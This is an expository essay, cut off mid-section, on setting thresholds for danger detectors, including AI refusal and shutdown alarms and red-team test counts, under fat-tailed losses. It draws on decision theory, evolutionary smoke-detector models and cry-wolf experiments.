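Sometimes losses have an obvious upper bound, as when a war can't kill more people than are alive. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) use such bounds to get a finite mean from data whose mean seems infinite. They stretch the scale of losses so that the upper bound becomes infinite, fit a power-law tail to the stretched data, and convert the result back to the original scale. They call the result a shadow mean because it isn't immediately visible in the data.

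For the worst dangers, however, the cap may be too high to help. Suppose a needless refusal costs a user $1, and the worst possible miss kills all eight billion people, with each life valued at $10 million. The cap is then 80 quadrillion F. At an index of 1, the average loss is still only about 3,400F, but at an index of 0.5 it is 2.8 billion F. Counting the people who would have been born later raises the cap further, and whether to count them is an ethical question that can't be settled with loss records.

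What there is to lose is also smaller if something else may destroy it anyway. Let g be the value of each period of normal life, and q the chance in each period that some other cause ends it. Each period, the detector can raise an alarm at cost F or accept a further chance p of ruin. Always raising the alarm is worth (g − F)/q in total, and always staying silent is worth about g/(p + q). The alarm is the better policy when

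p > qF/(g − F)

If q, the chance of loss from the other causes, is one in 1,000 per period and an alarm reduces a period's value by 1%, the break-even probability is about one in 100,000. So the threshold can be above zero even when the loss is irreversible. It reaches zero only if q is zero, meaning that the alarms could keep people safe forever.

### When false alarms are dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction also has risks. Banning a modified crop may prevent an ecological disaster, but it may also leave people hungry. Taleb, Read and colleagues try to avoid this paralysis by limiting the principle to systemic ruin. They would severely restrict genetically modified organisms, because they think the harm could spread across the world. They don't treat nuclear energy the same way, because they consider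 its harm more limited and better understood.

This answers Sunstein's objection when only one option threatens ruin, since hunger in one region, however terrible, would not end humanity. But it fails when both options threaten ruin. Suppose releasing an AI system might cause a global catastrophe, and withholding it might leave people defenceless against a pandemic. The rule treats both losses as infinite, so it can't be used to choose between them. The natural fallback is to choose whichever option makes ruin less likely, but that requires estimating the probabilities that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

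Fat-tailed losses can raise the threshold even when average costs are finite. The case for a low threshold relied on false alarms costing no more than F. Suppose one false alarm in a million sets off a catastrophe that costs 100 million F, as a false warning of nuclear attack might. This adds 100F to the average cost of a false alarm. If the average miss costs 1,382F, the break-even probability rises from 0.07% to 6.8%.

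Near-zero thresholds are much easier to defend for alarms that trigger refusals than for those that trigger abrupt shutdowns. Wrongly refusing a question about pesticides usually wastes some of one person's time, and it is hard to see how it could kill thousands. But halting software while it is balancing a power grid could do great damage.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

A threshold of zero also lets anyone with a sufficiently alarming story set off the detector. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. The man thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a probability he gives it, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Letting tiny probabilities of vast stakes override everything else in this way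 is called fanaticism.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, say one in a million. This works badly for a detector that handles many requests. If ten million requests each carry a one in two million chance of disaster, the detector ignores them all, and the expected number of disasters is five. Treating all the requests as a single decision would avoid this, but then someone has to decide which risks belong together.

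Another response is to limit how much any outcome can matter, which is the cap again. A third is that more extravagant claims are less likely to be true. The man can safely keep his wallet if doubling the promised reward always makes the promise less than half as believable. A tail index above 1 means the same thing for losses, so this response is a claim about the tail.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either pass up enormous gains to avoid a minute increase in risk or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. A detector's alarm can depend on how bad the described outcome would be, but it should also require evidence that the danger is real, because describing a catastrophe takes no effort.

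### What data can settle

Much of this dispute is about the tail index, and records of past losses give only limited help in settling it. At an index of 1.1, the true average loss is 1,100F, but half of all missed dangers cause losses below 190F and 93% cause losses below the average. In a typical record of 50 misses, the largest loss is about 4,900F and the average is roughly 450F. Using that average in the rule would set the threshold at 0.22% instead of 0.09%. Occasionally a record contains a gigantic loss and its average is far too high, but in most records the average is too low.

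Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives similar figures for the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. Under that pattern, 92% of observations fall below the true average, and it takes about 100 billion observations to make an average as stable as 30 would under a bell curve, where 30 are enough for reasonable stability.

Cirillo and Taleb found the same bias in historical war deaths. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the shadow mean is almost three times the plain average of the recorded conflicts when smaller conflicts are included. In another version of the analysis, the plain average is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 7.5.

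This gives the owner of a detector a good reason to set a conservative threshold if M came from a plain average of past losses. Correcting M would be better still. Taleb recommends estimating the tail index first and calculating the average from that, because the index reflects the pattern of all the losses and so allows for large ones that haven't happened yet.

When the index is near 1, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated average loss. With 50 misses and a true index of 1.1, the usual 95% range for the index estimate runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the average loss could be anything from 350F to infinity. With 1,000 misses, the range for the average loss narrows to between 700F and 3,200F. That would be good enough to set a threshold, but it would require 1,000 missed catastrophes. Even then, the calculation assumes that losses larger than any in the record follow the same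 pattern as the smaller ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean results a developer needs from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers, before releasing the model. The developer weighs the possibility that the model produces harmful answers at some unacceptable rate against the possibility that it does so at half that rate. Each clean test slightly raises the odds of the lower rate. If releasing an unsafe model causes 100 times the loss of a needless delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall below 1 to 100 before release has the lower expected loss.

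The table shows how many tests without a harmful answer this takes, starting from even odds. The last column applies Kaur's formula to the cost ratio from the Pareto example with an index of 0.5.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean tests at a cost ratio of 100 | Clean tests at a cost ratio of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | about 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | about 230,000 |

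The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the top row at a cost ratio of 100 but far too few for the bottom row. The number of tests needed depends much more on how rare the harm is than on how large it is. A harm 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many tests, while a cost ratio 1,000 times higher needs only 2.5 times as many. If the loss is infinite, no number of clean tests is enough.

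These figures assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one prompt. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 variations, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The number of tests required then rises from 915 to roughly 3,100.

With better testers, far fewer tests can be enough. Suppose an expert who spends days attacking a model would succeed 90% of the time if it were unsafe and 10% of the time if it were safe. Three separate failed attacks would then be stronger evidence of safety than the 915 clean prompts. But Kaur chose these success rates for illustration, and a developer would have to measure them, partly by running the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability.

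### Pushing the miss rate towards zero

If a miss could cause an enormous loss, one response is to build a detector that almost never misses. Suppose a developer has 100 known dangers and sets the threshold at the score of the least suspicious one. The detector catches all 100, but there is still about a 1% chance that the next danger will score lower. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) try to reduce that chance to well below 1% by estimating how far below the lowest known score a new danger might fall.

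The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record. In the simplest case, it takes the ten lowest-scoring of the 100 dangers and measures their average distance below the eleventh. It then lowers the threshold by about three times that distance. In the bell-curve model, this cuts the miss rate to roughly one in 25,000. But unless the detector is very good, it also flags many harmless cases, about 97% of them with d′ = 2 and about half with d′ = 4.

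Gruffaz and colleagues compared their method with existing ones on four datasets covering credit card fraud, corruption and two kinds of medical screening. They counted how many harmless cases each method cleared for every dangerous case it missed. Theirs was especially competitive on corruption and on one of the screening datasets, and slightly weaker on fraud. However, none of the datasets contains more than 500 dangerous cases, and a method would have to catch about 1,500 without a miss for us to be 95% sure that its miss rate is below even one in 500. The experiments show that the method makes a useful trade-off but can't confirm a miss rate as low as the theoretical guarantee.

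The theory also assumes that the scores of dangerous cases have a thin tail, so dangerous cases that look very innocent are extremely rare. The theory puts no limit on how fat the tail of the losses can be. If the scores have a fat tail, the threshold may have to drop so far that the detector clears almost nothing. Attackers who disguise their requests could produce such a tail. One harmless case wrongly labelled as dangerous can also lower the threshold. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to check.

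As Qian argued, the miss rate should be proportional to 1/L for a loss of L, but the evidence needed grows only with log L. Reducing the miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million takes about twice as much independent evidence per case.

The number of labelled dangers needed to train Qian's detector grows slightly faster than L. Just confirming the two miss rates with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 and 3 million known dangers respectively, even if the detector missed none. Qian treats this as a one-time cost that a developer can spread over years of use, but the developer would have to simulate even the first 3,000 examples of a catastrophe that has never happened.

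The result also requires that the detector can distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones, that the developer knows an upper limit on how common the dangerous ones are, and that cases are independent over time. The independence condition rules out crises in which one disaster makes the next more likely, and such crises produce many fat tails.

If the average loss is infinite, no miss rate above zero is low enough. Qian's alternative is to limit the damage a miss can do, for example by capping how much money an AI agent can spend. In the Pareto example with an index of 0.5, lowering the cap from 100 million F to 1 million F cuts the average loss to 10,000F and raises the break-even probability tenfold, to 0.01%. The developer sets this cap, so it doesn't have to be guessed from past losses. But the cap covers only harm that passes through the limited channel, so a cap on spending does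 not limit the harm from a weapon recipe that the agent has published.

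## Evolutionary models and evidence of over-detection

For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to tell predators, poisons and infections from harmless things, and those with badly set thresholds left fewer descendants. Their defences have therefore been tuned on something closer to a long record of catastrophes, which no developer has. If the cost-ratio logic is right, the defences that survive should have low thresholds, and many of their alarms should be false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called this the smoke detector principle.

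### The smoke detector principle

Nesse began by asking why doctors can routinely use drugs to suppress pain, fever, cough, vomiting and anxiety, usually without harming the patient, even though these responses protect the body. Nesse recalls on a personal website finding an explanation in signal detection theory and at first not believing the calculations, in which false alarms vastly outnumbered responses to real danger.

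The main model appears in Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). It covers defences that are all or nothing, such as vomiting, a panic attack or flight. Let C be the cost of the defence and H the harm from a danger the animal ignores. If the defence protects completely, the animal should respond when

p > C/H

This is the break-even rule in different notation. An animal that flees a real lion still incurs the cost of flight, C, so a miss is worse than a hit by H − C, and F/(F + M) equals C/H. Most defences protect only partly, so in *What's Your Law?*, Nesse (2004) compares the cost of the defence with the expected harm it removes. If flight saves only half the animals that a predator attacks, the break-even probability doubles.

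Nesse gives the example of an animal that spends 300 kilocalories on a panicked flight and would lose the equivalent of 300,000 in an attack. It should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. Nesse writes that, on average, 999 of 1,000 flights at this threshold will be false alarms.

The figure of 999 false alarms in 1,000 applies only to flights from noises right at the threshold. The animal also flees from louder noises and from lions in plain sight, so its average alarm is more reliable than its weakest, as with the refusal trigger in the earlier example. A well-set threshold therefore produces at most 999 false alarms per 1,000 flights, and the usual share may be far lower.

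Nesse (2018) repeats this mistake in *The smoke detector principle*, using 100 calories for fleeing and 10,000 for a lion attack to conclude that 99% of responses will be false alarms. The security writer Bruce Schneier also repeats it in *Fear and Overreaction*, with nearly the same numbers for birds at a feeder. His phrase "99 percent false alarm rate" also confuses the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false.

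Nesse's 2005 paper also contains the correct calculation, a few paragraphs after the mistaken one. It uses two bell curves and a danger that does 1,000 times as much harm as the defence. The first three rows below follow Nesse's examples, and the last applies the same method to a rarer danger.

| Noises that come from a predator | d′ | Harmless noises that cause flight | Predators missed | Flights that are false alarms |
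|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99.3% | 0.0004% | 50% |
| 10% | 2 | 91% | 0.04% | 89% |
| 10% | 4 | 21% | 0.07% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16% | 16% | 99.5% |

The cost ratio is the same in every row, but the share of flights that are false alarms ranges from half to nearly all. In the last row, about one flight in 190 is from a real predator, five times the rate of one in 1,000. The animal in that row also ignores 16% of predators, so a low break-even probability doesn't guarantee a jumpy animal if danger is rare enough.

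The third row corrects an error in the paper. Nesse writes that sharper senses improve matters "only a little" because the best cutoff and the false-alarm rate stay the same when d′ rises from 2 to 4. But Nesse's figure of 65% is possible only if the cutoff moves and the share of harmless noises that cause flight falls from 91% to 21%. The combined cost of false alarms and misses then falls by 70%.

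Some animals have excellent evidence that predators are present. Young water fleas grow protective helmets only if the water contains chemicals that predators release when they digest other water fleas. This cue is hard to mistake for anything harmless, so water fleas have less need of a low threshold.

It is harder to tell how well the model fits real defences. Nesse found no measurements, for any biological defence, of how much signals of danger overlap with background noise. Nesse also infers from the amount of needless anxiety people feel that anxiety must do little harm compared with the harm it prevents. Using that conclusion to explain why there is so much anxiety would be circular. A fair test needs separate evidence about both harms.

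The success of drugs that block defences is also weaker evidence of over-detection than it looks. Patients may do well without one defence because the body has others, or because they have medical care and a warm bed. Blocking a defence can also do harm. Suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia, and doctors avoid antidiarrhoeal drugs in *Shigella* infections, where the diarrhoea seems to help. Nesse pointed out that nobody had run the trials needed to settle many of these questions, such as whether lowering a fever prolongs influenza.

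The principle also does not justify every precaution. Nesse gives the example of the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is less than one in 100,000, and he suspects that some towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

### Graded responses and adjustable thresholds

Fever, pain and coughing are defences that vary in degree. The best level of such a defence is the point at which a little more would do as much harm as it prevented. In one of Nesse's illustrations, L units of defence do 0.05L of harm, and the threat still does 1/(L + 0.1). Total harm is lowest, at 0.44, when L is about 4.4.

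The curve is much steeper below that point. Three units too few raise the total by 69%, while three too many raise it by 14%. A body that can't control the level precisely should therefore aim above that point. If it is equally likely to land three units above or below its target, the best target is about 6.3. This margin has the same basis as the one for badly calibrated probabilities.

For some defences, fitness falls more steeply when the response is too strong than when it is too weak. A high enough fever can cause seizures, and severe diarrhoea can kill through loss of fluid. Nesse concludes that the best target level for such a defence is lower than it would be if the body could control the response exactly.

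Thresholds also change with experience. Animals that meet a cue repeatedly without coming to harm respond to it less, and exposure therapy for phobias uses the same process. But after each attack it survives, an animal has reason to think predators are more common than it had supposed, so it should flee more readily.

Encountering danger lowers the threshold for alarm, and Nesse suggests that panic disorder may be this adjustment running out of control. A panic attack with no danger present lowers the threshold as if the danger had been real, which makes another attack more likely. An adjustable threshold works only if the animal can eventually learn which alarms were false, and someone who has a panic attack in a shopping centre and then stays at home never learns that the shopping centre was safe.

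### Error management theory

Nesse wrote about bodily defences and emotions. In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) applied the idea to judgements about other people. They argued that if one kind of mistake was repeatedly more harmful to our ancestors than the other, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake. Johnson and colleagues (2013) note that the conditions for such a bias are common, though they sound restrictive, since people rarely know exact probabilities and the two errors are rarely equally harmful.

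*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) illustrates the theory with a stick that might be a snake. In the example, there are nine sticks for every snake, and stepping aside needlessly costs one unit. If missing a snake also costs one unit, a person should move only on strong evidence of a snake. If it costs 50, the person should move even when the evidence is five times as likely to come from a stick as from a snake.

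Haselton and Nettle's second example concerns a woman judging whether a man would stay and help raise a child. They assume that 40% of men would desert, and that she loses 30 units by trusting a deserter and five by doubting a faithful man. Before trusting a man, she should then require evidence about four times as likely to come from a faithful man as from a deserter. They describe this as a bias against believing in commitment, but it follows the same principle as the smoke detector if desertion counts as the danger.

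*The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) mentions applications of signal detection theory beyond psychology, to the immune system and to plants. A plant that makes toxins against insects that never arrive wastes resources it could have used to grow, while one that waits too long may lose its leaves.

### Tests in animals and people

Some of the better evidence comes from food aversion. Many animals, including people, avoid a food for years after being sick once, even if the sickness came hours after the meal. The avoided food is often safe, so this defence produces many false alarms. The theory predicts that animals that don't benefit from the defence should lack it, and vampire bats do. They drink only blood, straight from a living animal, so they have no spoiled food to avoid and nothing else to eat if they avoided blood. This comparison is persuasive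 because there is a known reason why missed threats and false alarms have different consequences for vampire bats than for other animals. But it rests on only one species, which differs from other animals in many ways besides its diet.

Fear of snakes is the standard human example. Experimenters showed volunteers pictures, some followed by an electric shock, and then asked how often each kind of picture had come with a shock. People overestimated the link between shocks and snakes or spiders, but not between shocks and flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. The outlets are an important control because they are far more likely than snakes or spiders to shock anyone today. The overestimate was strongest in people who already feared the animals, but people with little fear also showed it when the experimenters included more snake pictures.

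Hearing provides similar evidence. Volunteers judged that a sound of rising loudness was closer and moved faster than an equally distant sound of falling loudness. The theory predicts an error in this direction, because a sound that grows louder usually comes from something approaching, and it is safer to be ready too early than too late.

The studies of courtship are harder to interpret. In a study of 217 people, Haselton and Buss found that women rated men's commitment lower than men did. They found the same in a second study of 289 people, and also identified a condition that corrects men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest. Earlier studies had repeatedly found this tendency. In laboratory conversations between a man and a woman who had just met, the man rated the woman's interest higher than she or female observers did.

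These results show that men and women disagree, but not who is wrong. A woman may understate her interest on a questionnaire, and female observers may also understate it. Haselton and Buss also had men and women rate the behaviour of a third man, so that nobody was rating their own intentions, and women still rated his commitment lower than men did. This rules out simple boasting by the man concerned, but it doesn't show what such a man intends. The studies also didn't measure how much either mistake reduces the number of offspring, which the theory depends on.

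Whatever the bias, men and women agreed closely on which behaviours signal more interest or commitment, with correlations above 0.9. In signal detection terms, they seem to have similar evidence but different thresholds.

Another experiment tested whether fear moves the threshold. Participants, most of them white, watched a frightening film and then looked at photographs of neutral faces. The experimenters told them that the people in the photographs were hiding an emotion. After the film, participants saw more anger in the faces of men, especially Black and Arab men. The film did not change how much sexual arousal they saw, so fear did not simply make every face look more emotional. But the instructions had given participants a reason to expect hidden emotions, so their false alarms had more basis than they would have had outside the experiment.

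### Agency detection

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie used the theory to explain religion. Someone who finds twigs in an improbably neat pattern can suppose that a person or the wind arranged them. Wrongly blaming the wind is the worse mistake because it could mean walking into an enemy, whereas wrongly suspecting a person only wastes a little vigilance. Guthrie proposed that people therefore have a low threshold for detecting agents, meaning beings that act on purpose, and that belief in gods may be a by-product.

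Haselton and Nettle cite experiments in which people watch circles and squares move about a screen as evidence of over-detection. Viewers find it hard not to see the shapes as chasing, wanting or escaping. Children do the same by age four, and a study of Germans and Amazonian Indians suggests that the tendency is not limited to one culture.

However, the film results could equally be evidence of good detection, and the theory needs evidence of a low threshold. Many of these films depict a chase by design, so viewers who see one are correct. The cross-cultural study is even titled *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*. A proper test would mix scenes made by agents with scenes generated by chance, count misses and false alarms, and check whether false alarms increase when the consequences of a miss get worse. Explaining belief in gods would take several more steps, since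 a person who suspects an enemy behind the twigs can go and look, and so correct a false alarm.

The theory is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. It predicts that people should exaggerate threats to their health, but they tend to underestimate their chance of falling ill. Haselton and Nettle acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. They reply that people are really optimistic about their own efforts to stay well, and that trying in vain does less harm than not trying when it would have helped. This is possible, but if the theory can explain both optimism about illness and fear of it, observing either is only weak evidence for the theory. Their proposal can still be tested, because it implies that people should worry too much about whether others are infectious and be too confident in their own precautions.

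### Cautious action without a biased belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that error management theory conflates biased behaviour, in which one kind of error outnumbers the other, with biased beliefs, which depart systematically from what the evidence supports. Unequal costs explain biased behaviour without biased beliefs.

Their example is a film star in a bar. Suppose a missed opportunity costs him so much more than a rejection that he should approach any woman with at least a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested, and he knows it, he should approach every woman he meets and expect rejection 98% of the time. His behaviour looks deluded, but his beliefs are exactly right. (The example also keeps the threshold of 1% separate from the average of 2%, as the retellings of Nesse do not.)

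If that is all there is to error management, McKay and Efferson argue, it reduces to expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. They also show that an observer can infer little from behaviour. A man may approach more women because he thinks they are more likely to be interested, because he thinks a missed opportunity is worse, or because he is more confident that rejection would do him little harm in this setting. Countless combinations of these would produce the same number of approaches.

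Haselton and Nettle's definition of belief partly protects their claim of bias from criticism, because they count people as believing something if they behave or reason as if it were true. By that standard, anyone who steps around a stick in case it is a snake believes it is a snake, and the distinction between belief and behaviour disappears. But this definition also makes the claim much less surprising, as few people would say that someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain is biased about the weather.

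A better reply is that some of the experiments did measure beliefs. The volunteers who overestimated how often shocks followed snakes were asked about frequency and had nothing to gain from caution. In another experiment Haselton and Nettle cite, people watched an experimenter fill two bottles from the same box of sugar, then preferred the one labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". They lost nothing by choosing either bottle, so even faint unease would have been enough to decide the matter, and their choice is weak evidence of what they believed.

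McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs could be adaptive if we also assume that brains can't form accurate beliefs and then weigh them against costs. If evolution can't easily lower the threshold, exaggerating the probability has a similar effect.

An engineer doesn't face that constraint, and exaggerating a belief has a serious drawback because the belief may be used for many decisions, while a threshold applies to only one. A walker who steps aside at every rustle because it takes little effort can still judge correctly whether to buy antivenom. A walker who believes that a tenth of rustles are snakes, when only a hundredth are, will step aside just as often but may buy antivenom that isn't worth its price. Similarly, if an engineer inflates a detector's score for safety, the error will carry over to any other decision that uses the score.

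### Dangers that last

All these models treat each decision as the animal's last. Trimmer and colleagues show that much changes when more decisions follow. In their model, an animal stores energy and can breed once it has ten units. At each step it hears an uncertain signal of danger and either feeds, for a net gain of one unit, or flees and loses one. It dies if it feeds while a predator is there, or if its energy runs out.

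The error costs are now outputs of the model rather than inputs. Take an animal with five units when predators are present 10% of the time. Its chance of living to breed is 90.4% if it feeds safely and 85.6% if it flees. A false alarm therefore lowers that chance by 4.9 percentage points and a miss lowers it by 85.6, so the cost ratio is about 17.5 and the break-even probability is 5.4%. With d′ = 2, the animal should flee from a quarter of harmless signals and ignore 9% of predators. Even though a miss is fatal, there is a limit to how cautious the animal should be, because it will starve if it always flees.

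In Trimmer and colleagues' model, the animal's best threshold for fleeing rises when predators are more common. The standard rule implies the opposite, since a higher base rate makes any given signal more likely to be real. But more predators also make fleeing less beneficial. An animal that flees has to make up the lost meal later, when predators are just as common, so fleeing mostly postpones the risk. The animal also has less to lose if it is caught, because its prospects are worse. When predators are rare, it can flee from a faint rustle and feed later at little risk.

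The standard result holds, rather than its reversal, when fleeing leaves the animal's energy unchanged. It also holds when the danger is likely to pass soon, because waiting then avoids it. If disease or accidents may kill the animal whatever it does, the best threshold first falls and then rises as predators become more common. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a model of animals that listen to other species' warnings, likewise starts from the standard payoffs and then covers the case where energy reserves run down.

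Trimmer and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from real animals. In one experiment, cichlid fish that had lived with high background risk responded less intensely to chemical alarm cues than fish used to low risk. A review they also cite found the wider evidence somewhat mixed. Habituation could also explain the cichlid result. If the fish had met many warnings and few attacks, they may have learned that the warnings meant little.

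Observers therefore can't judge how dangerous an animal's environment is from how jumpy it seems. Schneier argues that city birds fly from feeders as if they still lived in a forest full of predators, and mentions never having seen a predator take one. Several readers replied that they had, and one reported that hawks took a bird from a relative's feeders about every three days. Neither Schneier's observation nor these anecdotes can establish the predation rate. If birds flee at every possible sign of danger, most attacks fail, and an observer will see many false alarms and hardly any deaths.

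### Losses that selection can't average

Natural selection sets a threshold by trial and error over many lives. Some animals flee too late and die, some flee too often and go hungry, and those in between leave more descendants. This process doesn't require anyone to estimate a cost ratio, and the defences it has produced roughly match the predictions of the break-even rule. That is a reason to trust the rule for errors that are frequent and limited in size.

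An animal's losses are never fat-tailed in the sense that matters for a global catastrophe, because it can lose at most its own future offspring and perhaps some of its relatives'. In the model of Trimmer and colleagues, that maximum loss is smaller than the total loss from 20 false alarms. Evolved thresholds are therefore no guide to how to treat a loss thousands of times greater than any on record.

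The harm that false alarms do to others also doesn't affect selection. When frightened people mistake a stranger's neutral face for an angry one, much of the harm falls on the stranger. A threshold that helped our ancestors reproduce could still be bad for a society, or for a company whose false alarms inconvenience its users.

A loss that kills the whole population poses a different problem. Suppose half a population is cautious and half is bold, and the bold leave 1% more offspring because they waste less time on false alarms. Suppose also that each generation has a one in 1,000 chance that a bold individual causes a disaster that kills everyone, including the cautious. The population has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 generations. If it survives, the bold will outnumber the cautious by roughly 21,000 to one.

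A disaster that spared the cautious would select for caution, since the survivors would pass it on. Droughts and epidemics may have shaped detection thresholds in this way. But when one individual's miss kills everyone, caution never gives an individual an advantage, and selection keeps raising the threshold until the disaster comes. For any generation still alive, every past alarm about that disaster would have been false.

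## Experiments on how people respond to frequent false alarms

An animal that hears a rustle is both the detector and the one that runs. Most man-made alarms split these jobs, so that a machine sounds the alarm and a person decides whether to act on it. The break-even rule assumes that the person always acts. If people act on only some alarms, and acting always works, the share of harm averted is

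hit rate × response rate

A detector with a 99% hit rate averts about 5% of the harm if people heed its alarms 5% of the time. A detector with a 90% hit rate averts 54% if people heed its alarms 60% of the time. The second detector prevents about eleven times as much harm, even though it misses ten times as many dangers.

If false alarms cause the drop in response rate, the loss from each one exceeds F, the loss from the needless response alone. Suppose each false alarm makes people 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond to the next real danger, which would do harm M. The total loss from a false alarm is then F + 0.001M. At M = 1,000F, this total is 2F, which raises the break-even probability from 0.1% to 0.2%.

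The change is much greater for very large losses. At M = 100,000F, the break-even probability would ordinarily be 0.001%, but with this loss of attention it is about 0.1%. It stays there for any larger M, because a worse catastrophe also increases the harm from failing to respond to an alarm. So if false alarms reduce attention even slightly, and a person has to act on the alarm, the argument for a threshold near zero no longer holds.

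### Ignoring alarms and matching their precision

Psychologists call this loss of attention the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments in the early 1980s. The first experiments used only a threat that didn't materialise, and later ones added situations in which people could protect themselves or had other work to do. Breznitz found a strong and reliable effect, but he deliberately used intense threats so that differences between people would matter less.

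Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students other tasks to do while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were real. The other 10% answered nearly all or nearly none. More urgent alarms and easier tasks changed the response rates only modestly.

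Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. With a precision of 25%, someone who matches by answering a random quarter of the alarms makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If a miss does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm, it is best to answer every alarm. Whatever the ratio of harms, answering a random quarter is never better than both answering all of them and ignoring all of them.

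In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that a group's average response rate can look like matching even when many of its members are not matching. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied its precision from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty, and they told the students these figures after a practice session.

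In the final block of trials, students answered about 16% of the alarms when the precision was 10%, and almost all when it was 70% or 90%. But individual responses varied at lower precision. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

This is a cry-wolf effect, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. The students lost two points for either a miss or a false alarm, so ignoring the alarms was the right choice whenever fewer than half were real. Manzey and colleagues note that this would change if misses were far worse than false alarms.

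In the earlier worked example, the best cutoff for the d′ = 2 detector catches 98.4% of dangers, but only 1.7% of its alarms are real. People who match their response rate to that share would answer 1.7% of alarms and avert 1.7% of the harm. The best cutoff for such people is far higher. It catches only 31% of dangers, but a third of its alarms are real, and people avert about 10% of the harm. With a d′ = 4 detector, they could avert up to about 73%, much more than any cutoff on the weaker detector would allow.

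### When people can check the alarm

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check the raw data behind an alarm before responding. A check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but the students couldn't do their other task while checking. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than nine in ten. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms in that condition, compared with 87% when only 10% of alarms were false. In the latter condition, many students acted without checking.

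The checks took time from the other task. Among students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, output on that task was about a fifth lower than in the first experiment. Students also checked more than the points justified. Acting on an alarm with a precision of 90% carried the same 10% risk of losing two points as ignoring one with a precision of 10%, but students were far more willing to take the risk when it meant acting on the alarm. They may have taken the story about a chemical plant seriously and thought a miss was worse. Manzey and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people forgive themselves more easily for an error made by following a machine than for one made by ignoring it.

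Making the check longer had little effect. In the third experiment, checking an alarm took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. A heavier workload had more effect. When another 60 students also had a third task, the 12 whose alarms had a precision of 10% ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. But at a precision of 30%, checking was still the most common response.

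A person with enough time and a quick way to check each alarm can therefore tolerate a lot of false alarms, at least for the length of an experiment. The sessions lasted under an hour, and the students were paid for each correct decision. A worker who has seen thousands of false alarms over several years may behave differently.

### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when it sounds, and reliance is taking no special action while it is silent. On his account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. If so, a low threshold would help a busy person, because a detector that rarely misses lets them stop watching for the danger themselves.

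The results from Manzey and colleagues broadly fit this. In the first experiment, when at least 86% of silences were correct, students left more than 90% of the silent cases alone, even though at least half of the alarms they heard were false. Once students could check cases, they responded to misses. When the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%, the share of silent cases they checked rose from almost none to about 40%. With the third task added, the same fall raised the share they checked to only about 9%.

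However, other researchers have found that false alarms reduce reliance too, perhaps because people come to see the whole system as unreliable. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues weren't well suited to settling this, because they varied precision by changing the base rate, which made silences more trustworthy whenever it made alarms less trustworthy.

### Weather warnings and weak effects

The students at the simulated plant lost the same amount for either error. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested a case where a miss costs more than a false alarm. Students played the manager of a road company and decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so the break-even probability was 20%. A computer advised salting whenever the chance of a freeze reached a threshold, which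 differed between groups. Some groups also saw the chance of a freeze as a percentage.

After LeClerc removed students who seemed not to take the task seriously, 354 were left. The costs in the table are expected costs per night.

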